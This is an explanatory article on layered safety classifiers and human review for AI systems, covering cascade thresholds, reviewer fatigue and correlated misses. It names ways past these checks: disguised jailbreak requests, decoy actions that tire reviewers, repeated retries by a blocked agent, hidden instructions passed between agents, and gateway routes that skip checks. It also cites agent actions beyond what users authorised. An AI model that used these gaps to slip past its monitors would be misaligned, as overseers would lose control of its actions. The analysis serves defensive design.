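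The weights of 50 for false positives and 5 for misses apply to error rates, not individual errors, so they don't make a false alarm ten times as bad as a missed attack. If one request in 10,000 is an attack and nearly all the others are ordinary, a one-point rise in the false-positive rate affects about 10,000 times as many requests as a one-point rise in the miss rate. The weights then imply that a single missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a single false alarm. If one request in 100 is an attack, the ratio is only about 10. The low weight on security-like requests may also reflect how few there are. That weight had no effect on the threshold, because the validation data contained only ordinary requests and attacks. Kramár and colleagues used it only to compare classifiers on the test data.

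They raised the weight on misses from 1 to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. For the probe they selected, this reduced misses on short attack prompts from 16.7% to 8.6%. False positives rose from 0.2% to 0.7% on ordinary traffic and from 2.0% to 6.7% on short security-like prompts. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the higher weight causes about 600 extra false positives on ordinary traffic for each extra attack caught, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 600 times as bad as a false positive.

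Differences in stakes, base rates and available actions can push the right threshold much lower. The numbers below are invented and again assume a classifier trained on half-harmful data. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Situation | Act above this probability | Act above this raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal is the only option, a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, 1 request in 10,000 is harmful | 0.1% | 0.91 |
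| A miss is 10,000 times as bad | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 1 request in 1,000 is harmful | 0.01% | 0.09 |
| A weaker model can answer, with r = 0.2 and d = 0.1 | 0.00125% | 0.012 |

All three changes plausibly apply to Fable 5. Kramár and colleagues were protecting Gemini 2.5 Flash, an earlier and less capable model. Anthropic says that the hacking ability of the model underlying Fable 5 makes it "uniquely attractive to malicious actors", which suggests a higher base rate and higher stakes, and it considers misuse in biology potentially catastrophic. It also sends most flagged requests to another capable model instead of refusing them. Kramár and colleagues say only that a flag can trigger "a misuse mitigation", so it is less clear how much harm their false alarms do. Neither company has published its base rate or its estimate of the harm from a miss, so we can conclude from the calculation that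 both choices can be reasonable, but not that either is right.

The two companies also agree more than the weights suggest. Both tolerate false positives on harmless requests that resemble attacks, which is where most of the false positives added by a safety margin ought to occur. They disagree more sharply about ordinary programming. Kramár and colleagues counted coding prompts as ordinary traffic in their test data and gave false positives on them the highest weight, while Anthropic accepted more flags on routine coding and debugging when it retrained its cybersecurity classifier in June 2026.

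## Sending uncertain cases to a second check

An operator can send a doubtful request to another classifier or a person before allowing or blocking it. In a cascade, a check that uses little compute screens every case and passes some to a check that is slower or uses more compute. Google DeepMind and Anthropic each described a cascade in January 2026, and Anthropic now uses another cascade to decide what its coding agent may do on a user's computer.

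### What the first check can decide alone

There are two main designs. In one, the first stage has two thresholds. It clears requests that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the higher one, and sends the ambiguous ones in between to a second check. In the other, the first stage has a single threshold and can only clear a request or send it to the second check, so the system never blocks anything on the first score alone.

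In the clear-or-escalate design, the second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms, including the confident ones. The second stage has more requests to examine, because it also receives those that the first would otherwise have blocked. Neither design catches a harmful request that the first stage clears, since the second stage never receives it.

Suppose the first stage of a clear-or-escalate system flags a share f₁ of benign requests and misses a share m₁ of harmful ones. The second stage's rates, on the cases it receives, are f₂ and m₂. For the whole cascade,

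false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

false-negative rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

If f₁ is 5%, m₁ is 2%, f₂ is 1% and m₂ is 5%, the cascade has a false-positive rate of 0.05% and a false-negative rate of 6.9%. Out of a million requests, 100 of them harmful, it blocks about 500 benign ones and 93 harmful ones. In the earlier example with the same traffic, a single classifier flagged about 5,000 benign requests and 95 harmful ones.

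The second stage can only release requests that the first stage flagged, so it never reduces misses. But because it releases some of them, the operator can set the first threshold lower than would be tolerable if every flag led to a refusal. The operator has to measure f₂ and m₂ on escalated cases, because two classifiers often get the same cases wrong.

### Google DeepMind's probes with a language model behind them

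Kramár and colleagues use the two-threshold design. Their probe reads activations that Gemini has already computed, so it needs over 10,000 times less compute than a language model classifier. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its score is at or below τ₁ and as an attack if its score is at or above τ₂. If the score falls between the two thresholds, another Gemini model classifies the prompt, and the system uses that classification instead of the probe's.

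They first tried a symmetric band around the probe's usual threshold, then set the upper and lower thresholds independently. The second approach helps when one kind of error matters more, as it did under the weights they gave to false positives and misses.

On that weighted measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had an error of 2.04% and the selected probe alone 2.64%. Using the probe and deferring about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either. A cascade can also reportedly beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. Sending 8% of prompts, at average length, to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending every prompt, so the 8% and one-fiftieth figures probably describe different settings, or the deferred prompts were unusually short.

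The error bars are wide, and most of the settings they compared have overlapping confidence intervals. They also picked the best settings using the test data, which they don't consider a problem because they varied only one parameter. The results support the claim that a cascade can be about as accurate as Flash for far less money, but not that it is more accurate.

Deferring more cases to Flash eventually made the results worse, because Flash replaced some of the probe's correct answers with wrong ones. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro performed worse than Flash as the second stage at every level of cost. Pro raised fewer false alarms on short harmless security questions (6.7%, against 14.1% for Flash), but it missed more short attacks (16.0%, against 8.6%).

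The probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised, and Flash missed 21%. The cascade benefits from Flash's lower miss rate only on the disguised attacks that score between the thresholds. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn from synthetic examples based on written rules about what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions that guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The oldest checks prompts and responses separately. The "exchange classifier" checks each response together with its prompt. The other two are clear-or-escalate cascades, one with a small language model as its first stage and one with a probe.

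Paid testers tried to break each system. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions:

| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
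| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small language model | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cascading explains only part of the large savings. The first cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a factor of three came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model. The first stage still accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute. It used about a third as much compute per case as the second stage, but it examined every case, while the second stage examined only about 10% of traffic. Replacing the first stage with a probe, which takes almost no compute to run, cut the system's compute by another factor of eight.

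The security results are harder to compare. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts against the newest system. They would have found about four if it were as vulnerable as the oldest. The result is encouraging, but even a system as vulnerable as the oldest would do that well about one time in nine. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the testers' questions and rewards over time. Against the oldest system, testers found four methods that each got all eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They found one such method against the exchange classifier and none against the cascade with a probe.

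Cunningham and colleagues ran the probe cascade on real traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. Refusing every escalated request would have produced about 110 times as many refusals. This increase matters more because the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

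The second stage doesn't simply overrule the probe. For escalated cases, the system combines both raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These scores are on a logarithmic scale, where 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm. If the probe gives +4 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is +0.85, or a 70% probability. The classifier alone would have given 5%. This cascade is therefore more cautious than one where the second verdict replaces the first, because a request with a very high probe score is released only if the classifier's score is strongly negative.

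### Making it harder to clear a case

A clear-or-escalate system fails open on every case its first stage clears. An operator can reduce the risk of clearing a harmful case by requiring two lightweight checks to agree before a case skips the resource-intensive one.

*HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated alarms in water networks. The first stage was Jev, a commercial model that takes about a second to give a probability for each of a fixed set of answers. Jev classified each alarm as a cyberattack, a physical fault, unusual but normal operation or a faulty sensor. An alarm skipped further review only if Jev chose one of the last two and a set of hand-written rules gave the same answer. If the call to Jev failed, the alarm always went to review.

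The system cut a slower language model's reviews by 35% to 38% without a loss of accuracy. Requiring agreement reduced the average number of physical faults that the first stage cleared from 8.4 to 1.9 per test set. Most test sets had 200 cases.

The check worked less well on unfamiliar events. In one new test set, 21 of the 76 cases that the system cleared were attacks. The slower model recognised few of these attacks itself, so sending it every case would not have caught most of them. But even a wrong verdict of "physical fault" would have led someone to investigate. The slower model alone gave 20 of the 50 attacks a verdict other than harmless, and adding the screen reduced this to 15.

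### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands and change files on a user's computer. It used to ask the user to approve most of these actions. In auto mode, which became the default on several plans in August 2026, a classifier reviews them instead. File reads and most edits inside the project skip the classifier. All actions that could do more damage go through two stages of review, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

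The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and is prompted to "err on the side of blocking". If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the action and reasons before answering. Both stages see what the user asked for and which commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's explanations, because these might persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
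|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Out of 1,000 dangerous actions like the 52 real ones, the first stage would catch 934 and the full pipeline 830. The second stage therefore releases 104 of the 934 that the first caught, or about 11%. It releases about 4% on the synthetic leaks, and 95% of the first stage's false alarms.

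Whether this is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the second stage is worth having as long as a missed dangerous action is less than about 7,800 times as bad as a needless block. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, the limit falls to about 780. A ratio below 780 seems plausible for a developer's test project, but not for a company's only copy of its customer database.

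The 17% is about 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Reasoning can help a classifier allow harmless commands that look alarming, but it can also produce a mistaken justification for allowing dangerous ones.

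### Letting a blocked agent try again

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent is notified and continues working. It is instructed to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Anthropic calls this "deny-and-continue". A false positive then usually leads to one retry, whereas ending the session at every block would make long tasks impractical even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

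After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. If false positives were independent, three in a row would happen only about once in 16 million sequences. Three blocks in a row therefore mean that the agent keeps trying something dangerous or that the classifier keeps making the same mistake. According to *Permission modes*, a page in Anthropic's current documentation, the usual reason for repeated blocks is that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, such as whether a server belongs to the user's company. A person who has that information can resolve the case in seconds.

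Retries also give a misguided agent more chances. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. Repeated attempts at the same action probably get similar verdicts, so the real figure should be lower than 43%, but it is still higher than 17%.

Anthropic originally ended an unattended run after too many blocks. Now, if the run has no way to request approval, blocked actions still don't happen, but the agent keeps working. This means a few false alarms no longer end an overnight job, but the agent can also keep trying with nobody watching and the classifier as the main safeguard.

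### Do people settle doubtful cases better?

Many systems treat a human decision as the final and most reliable check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of people in this role. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the study replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

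The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Only auto mode blocked 800 of the commands, and only the testers blocked six. If Anthropic had asked these testers to make the final decision on everything auto mode blocked, and they had behaved the same way, they would have released 800 of the 937 commands. This is a pessimistic estimate, because people who know that a classifier has flagged a command would probably look harder.

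The study has several limits:

- Anthropic ran it on its own product and published it while announcing that auto mode would become the default.
- The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs.
- The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the study measured whether people were paying attention more than how well they judge difficult cases.
- Anthropic reports no false-positive rate for either side in this study.

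Data from real use suggest the same thing. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The evidence against routine approval prompts is strong, but it is much less relevant to an expert who gets one unusual case and enough time to study it. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts about individual actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans for a whole task. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

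### Reviewers get tired and queues fill up

The testers became less careful over a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Professional code reviewers show a similar pattern over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval rates for code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, and the size of the agents' changes stayed the same, which makes it less likely that the reviewers had simply learned to trust good work.

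Some prompts are also too hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine no matter what the script contains.

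Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when each escalation tires the reviewer. The simulated reviewer is perfect for a certain number of cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to 20%. A guard model scored 125 deliberately difficult agent actions, and Turan varied how many of them went to the reviewer:

| Cases before the reviewer tires | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | If the system escalates everything |
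|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, escalating everything was never the safest choice, because harmless cases tired the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrived. This result follows from assumptions about fatigue that Turan didn't fit to real people. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many routine ones. In the simulation, a guard that escalated fewer routine actions withstood about twice as many of these decoys.

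The probe in Anthropic's cascade would escalate 55,000 out of a million requests. At two minutes each, people would need about 230 eight-hour shifts to review them, but only about two shifts to review the 500 or so that remain after the second classifier. It therefore makes sense to have people review cases only after the second automated check, or only on appeal.

Waiting times rise sharply as reviewers approach their limit. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each case can handle 30 an hour. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals, the average case takes 10 minutes from arrival to decision if 24 arrive each hour, and 40 minutes if 28.5 arrive. At 30 or more, the queue grows without limit. For someone waiting for a chatbot's answer, a 40-minute delay amounts to a refusal, so an overloaded queue fails closed in practice. The operator needs a rule for when the queue is full, as well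 as for when the second check is down.

Reviewers' exhaustion may go unnoticed because their decisions still arrive on time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this kind of overload can exist long before anything visibly fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors among the cases to see whether reviewers catch them, and scheduling reviews for when people are alert. The planted errors let an operator measure the reviewers' miss rate.

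### Setting the threshold with about 100 labels

An operator could choose a deferral threshold by trying several on labelled cases and keeping the cheapest one that seems accurate enough. This often fails when there are few labels. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem on a different task, deciding which of two answers is better. Jev judged each case first, and cases below a confidence threshold went to GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive model.

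They ran both models on the labelled cases and simulated the cascade at each threshold. A case scores −1 if only GPT-6 is right, +1 if only the cascade is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score, d̄, is the cascade's gain or loss in accuracy compared with sending every case to GPT-6.

Suppose the operator will accept a loss of two percentage points, and picks the threshold that defers the fewest cases while keeping d̄ at or above −0.02. In repeated trials, thresholds chosen this way lost more than two points on other cases 40% to 50% of the time, however many labels were used. The chosen threshold tends to be right at the limit, so a little chance variation is enough to exceed it. The labelled cases were also mostly easy, which hid losses on the hard ones.

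The better rule requires a pessimistic estimate to pass:

d̄ − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

Here, s is the standard deviation of the case scores and n is the number of cases. The left side is a lower confidence bound, and the true average should fall below it only about 5% of the time. If no threshold passes, every case goes to the second stage.

In one set of 100 labelled cases, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, which satisfied the first rule. Its lower bound was −4.3 points, so the second rule led to a threshold of 0.95 instead, which lost nothing. With about 100 labels, the second rule reduced the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%. Setting separate thresholds for the easy and hard types of case reduced the risk to below 1%.

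The researchers then tested the method live on 570 new cases from two sources where Jev was weak. Jev alone was right 76.1% of the time. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%. It escalated 74% of cases, as a cautious rule should when the first stage is weak, so it saved only a quarter of the cost.

To test a safety classifier, the operator should collect harmful requests that the second stage catches and count how many the first stage clears. A hundred randomly chosen requests would probably include no harmful ones, so a first stage that cleared everything would appear to lose nothing. If the first stage clears none of the harmful requests, the formula above gives a lower bound of zero, which is too optimistic. The Neyman–Pearson formula for the minimum number of examples works better. To be 95% sure that the loss is below 2%, an operator needs 149 such requests, none of them cleared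 by the first stage.

Other methods provide formal guarantees. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) chooses a threshold that meets an accuracy target with a stated probability, and can set a separate threshold for each verdict. An operator could then require more confidence to clear a request than to block it. *CascadeFilter* (2026) certifies a pair of thresholds from one labelled sample and accounts for the chance that some of the many possible pairs look good by luck.

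CascadeFilter's guarantee applies to a fixed collection of documents from which the labelled sample is drawn at random. Like the conformal guarantees, it therefore doesn't cover attackers who change their requests. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied whether confidence is still a reliable basis for deferring cases once the inputs change.

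## How one wrong classification spreads to later safeguards

If the first classifier in a cascade clears a harmful request, later stages never check it. The same classification may also determine which model answers, how much the system logs, which cases people review first and what goes on the account's record. One mistake can therefore affect a user long after the request that caused it.

### The first stage sets a ceiling

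Suppose the first stage flags 90% of harmful requests and passes only flagged requests to the second stage, which catches 95% of the harmful ones it receives. Together they catch 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of harmful requests. If attackers then find an unfamiliar kind of request that the first stage flags only 60% of the time, the two stages catch 57% of those requests. A perfect second stage would raise this to only 60%, while restoring the first stage to 90% would bring it back to 85.5%.

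An operator could easily overlook the decline because the second stage still catches 95% of what reaches it, and the drop in flags looks like the result of fewer attacks.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, a system card for an agent that can browse the web and run commands, describes a cascade of this kind. A fast classifier picks out anything related to biology, and a reasoning model then decides whether it is dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, the fast classifier caught 96.0% of biology content and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of dangerous content. Multiplying these rates wouldn't give the detection rate of the whole system, because OpenAI tested the first stage on examples that resembled ordinary traffic and the second on deliberately hard ones. The system also checks user messages, tool calls and final answers, so an attack may have to get past it several times. But the fast classifier may catch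 less than 96.0% of biology content from attackers, who can disguise the subject. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to refer to chemicals as "food flavorings".

A first stage that can also block requests by itself adds false positives that no later stage corrects. *CT0* (2026) reports a test of a cascade on 300 harmful and 210 harmless requests, in which a slower model judged only the requests that a fast classifier scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The cascade missed 7.0% of the harmful requests and flagged 15.2% of the harmless ones, compared with 3.7% and 14.3% for the slower model alone. The cascade saved money by using the slower model for only a quarter of the requests.

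### Requiring two flags or only one

A clear-or-escalate cascade requires confirmation, so it blocks a request only if both stages flag it. A screening system blocks a request if either stage flags it, so the second stage has to examine everything the first one cleared. Screening lets the second stage catch harmful requests that the first one missed, but the system also blocks every harmless request that either stage wrongly flags.

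In this example, the first stage catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 5% of benign ones. The second stage, if it ran on all traffic, would catch 95% and flag 1%:

| Rule | Harmful requests caught | Benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm, if errors are independent | 85.5% | 0.05% |
| Confirm, however errors overlap | 85% to 90% | 0% to 1% |
| Screen, if errors are independent | 99.5% | 5.95% |
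| Screen, however errors overlap | 95% to 100% | 5% to 6% |

Overlap between the safeguards' errors affects the lowest error rates most. Depending on the overlap, confirming might flag one benign request in 2,000 or one in 100, and screening might miss one harmful request in 200 or one in 20.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, measured both rules on requests that combine a picture with a question. Asking how to serve a dish, for example, is harmless if the photo shows fresh food and harmful if the food is spoiled. The first stage was a probe, and the second was another run of the model with safety instructions. These are the results for SmolVLM2, the smaller of their two models, on two benchmarks:

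| System | VSCBench: caught / falsely flagged | MSSBench: caught / falsely flagged | Added time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 34.9% / 2.4% | 40.3% / 6.7% | 0.2 ms |
| Second stage alone | 10.1% / 5.4% | 26.0% / 3.3% | 223 ms |
| Confirm | 4.2% / 0.0% | 16.9% / 0.0% | 44 to 63 ms |
| Screen | 20.6% / 3.6% | 23.4% / 1.1% | 202 to 203 ms |

Confirming eliminated the false positives but, on VSCBench, also lost almost nine in ten of the probe's detections. Screening caught less than the probe alone, which was possible only because the thresholds had changed. Zhang and colleagues set thresholds to keep each whole system's false positives within 5% on calibration data, so the two stages had to share that limit. The weak second stage probably produced some of the allowed false positives while adding few detections. Screening also sent over 90% of requests to the second stage, so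 it saved little time.

### Why error rates don't simply multiply

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains the appeal of layered safeguards. If five safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, all five fail in one case in 10 billion. If they always fail on the same cases, all five fail in one case in 100.

For two safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact probability that both miss the same harmful input:

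P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.43. Hand-written rules missed more on their own (13.4%), but only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

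The rules were a useful addition only on subjects they covered. They missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud services and similar infrastructure. Adding rules for cloud services cut their overall miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges would have missed. These figures count a request for human review as a catch. If nobody is available to review, one of the judges Yang tested misses 9.8% of the actions instead of 1.4%.

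Safeguards can share blind spots for many reasons. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) notes that models from different companies may share training data, design choices and evaluation methods. *Agentic Security* (2026) calls two prompts to the same model "one detector with extra latency". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu, an Indian language, written in another alphabet. If the classifier that checks prompts can't read it, the one that checks answers probably can't either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

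Classifiers may also miss the same harmful requests that the model they protect fails to refuse. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) rewrote 647 harmful requests in blunt and indirect language. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones, and all four guard models flagged fewer of the indirect ones. Karne then tested monitors on the 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt form but answered in softer form. With false positives limited to 1%, the best single monitor missed 153. The best pair, which flagged a request if either monitor did, missed 163, and all seven monitors together missed 184, because sharing the 1% false-positive limit forced each monitor to use a stricter threshold.

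Rank correlation is a way to look for shared blind spots before choosing thresholds. It compares the order in which two classifiers rank the same attacks. In this invented example, 1 is the most suspicious:

| Attack | Classifier A | Classifier B | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The rank correlation is 0.9 between A and B and 0.3 between A and the probe. If each misses the two attacks it scores as least suspicious, A and B both miss attacks 4 and 5, but attack 5 is the only one that A and the probe both miss.

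Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with language model classifiers on real jailbreak attempts. The probe's ranking of the attempts correlated less with a classifier's ranking than two classifiers' rankings did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. But rank correlation also counts attacks that both safeguards in a pair catch easily, so an operator should check how many attacks both miss at the thresholds in use.

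Layers can also change each other's inputs, for example by adding instructions to the prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the parts of a seven-layer system separately and estimated a false-refusal rate of 60%, but the assembled system's rate was 83%.

### What inherits a wrong tier

When a system puts a request in the wrong risk tier, the safeguards that depend on the tier go wrong too:

| What depends on the tier | If the tier is too low | If the tier is too high |
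|---|---|---|
| Model choice | The strongest model helps an attacker | A weaker model answers a harmless question |
| Logging | The system keeps little evidence of the attack | The system stores more of an innocent user's data |
| Review priority | Nobody looks at the case | The case takes a reviewer's time |
| Account record | The attacker's record stays clean | Later requests face stricter checks |

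When the assigned tier is too low, the system skips the logging and review that might have exposed the mistake. A tier that is too high can create false evidence. In the earlier base-rate example, a score of 0.9 meant an 8.3% chance of harm on an account with past violations and 0.09% on an average account. If the past "violation" was a false positive, the system overestimates the risk of the next request that scores 0.9 by a factor of about 90, and a second mistaken flag then seems to confirm the first.

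OpenAI already carries signals over from one request to another. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model to be more conservative with users flagged as potentially high risk, across a broader range of dual-use requests. Another safeguard combines safety signals from several conversations, which is useful because a person's intent may become clear only over many messages. Anthropic also considers account trust signals as it works to block fewer legitimate requests, so a good record may help a user. But the record is only as reliable as the flags in it, and OpenAI's earlier rerouting of whole Codex accounts showed that a few flags can affect an entire account.

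### How flags add up

At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a user who sends 1,000 harmless requests has about a 39% chance of at least one flag if errors are independent:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 0.39

A person who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 1.4% chance of being flagged three or more times. If a million people each sent that many, a rule that restricts accounts after three flags would restrict about 14,000 of them.

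Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly, because one person's requests tend to involve the same subjects, language and files. Suppose 1% of users are specialists, such as virologists, with a false-positive rate of 4%, and everyone else has a rate of about 0.01%. The average is still 0.05%:

| Users | Average flags per 1,000 requests | At least one flag | At least three flags |
|---|---|---|---|
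| Everyone, if errors are evenly spread | 0.5 | 39% | 1.4% |
| Specialists | 40 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Everyone else | 0.1 | 10% | 0.02% |

The three-flag rule now restricts about 10,000 people, nearly all of them specialists. An operator who looked only at the average would think each had behaved extremely suspiciously.

Experiments confirm that false-positive rates vary between groups of requests. Karne set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts from one collection of chats, and the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of those from another. Zhang and colleagues took thresholds intended to flag 5% of benign cases on one benchmark and applied them to another, where they flagged up to 79.5%. Most operators would face a much smaller change, but a new language or profession could still raise the false-positive rate.

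Because Anthropic's classifiers also read files, search results and saved memory, users can be flagged for text they didn't write. If a shared folder contains a report on malware, every employee who asks about the folder might trigger a flag. A suspicious sentence in saved memory could trigger flags across many conversations. The system can't ignore such text, because attackers would then put their requests in files, but it can block a request without counting the flag against the user.

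A wrong classification can also spread from one agent to another. Suppose a research agent reads a web page with hidden instructions, and its classifier wrongly labels the page safe. The agent sends a summary and the label to a coding agent, which accepts the label without checking the page. If five more agents do the same, a 10% miss rate is still 10%. Checking again with the same classifier may not help much, because it will often make the same mistake. The label may also be wrong for the new task, since a page that is safe to summarise can be unsafe as a source of commands. The research agent should therefore pass on the original text, its source and the classifier's score, so that the coding agent can run a check suited to its own task. This takes more computing time and exposes the coding agent's classifier to the hostile text.

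### Remedies and their costs

Random audits of unflagged traffic can reveal what the first stage misses, but they need very large samples. If 100 requests per million are harmful and the first stage catches 90%, about 10 per million get through. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 cleared requests. At two minutes each, that is 1,250 eight-hour shifts. A strong classifier could screen the sample first and pass on the suspicious cases, but it would miss harmful requests in any blind spots it shares with the first stage. Audits also intrude on the privacy of people who did nothing suspicious. They don't help with wrongly blocked requests, where the operator never learns what would have happened.

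A second signal is most useful if it catches what the first stage misses, so an operator should not choose it on accuracy alone. Hand-written rules, identity checks and probes could all serve. The signal has to run on the requests that the first stage cleared, which are nearly all traffic, and it adds its own false positives. Running it on a random sample takes less compute and still measures how much the first stage misses, but it protects only the requests in the sample.

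Verdicts can expire after a set time or when the operator retrains the classifier. When Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, many of the old flags presumably became outdated. Rescoring old requests would remove only the outdated flags, but the operator would have to store their text. Expiry also helps patient attackers. In its threat model for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI assumes that someone trying to build a biological weapon would need to probe the model for weeks or months, so a flag that expires after a few days would be useless against that person.

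An operator can also require human review before several flags lead to a penalty, and count 40 flags from one file as a single event. In the example with specialists, reviewing every account at its third flag would mean about 10,000 cases, or 42 shifts at two minutes per case. Understanding a virologist's work would probably take longer, so the total would be higher. Real attackers would also keep their access while they waited for review. For the most serious harms, the operator could immediately restrict only the account's access to the flagged subject, and lift the restriction if a reviewer doesn't confirm it within a day.

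## What systems do when the classifier gives no answer

When a classifier returns no verdict, error-handling code that no one thought of as a safety decision often determines whether the request goes through. In 2025, this kind of code turned small data errors at Google Cloud and Cloudflare into global outages.

### How a verdict goes missing

A classifier usually gives no answer because of a timeout, an unreadable reply, a login failure such as an expired key, or more requests than it can handle. In Claude Code's auto mode, the conversation can also grow too long for the classifier to read, according to Anthropic's *Error reference*. A customer's own proxy server may cut a response short before the verdict arrives. Anthropic notes that a separate safety check sometimes refuses the classifier's own request. This probably happens most with alarming text, which most needs review.

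Other requests never reach a classifier because nobody connected one to the route they take. API7's AISIX gateway passes traffic between a company's applications and AI models and can run safety checks on it. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, part of its documentation, none of these checks runs on uploaded or downloaded files, even if the operator has set the system to fail closed. The usage records don't reveal the gap, because the field for the results is empty. A check attached to one model doesn't run when a request reaches that model through a group of models. If someone deletes a check's last attachment, the check stops running, and the gateway logs a single warning.

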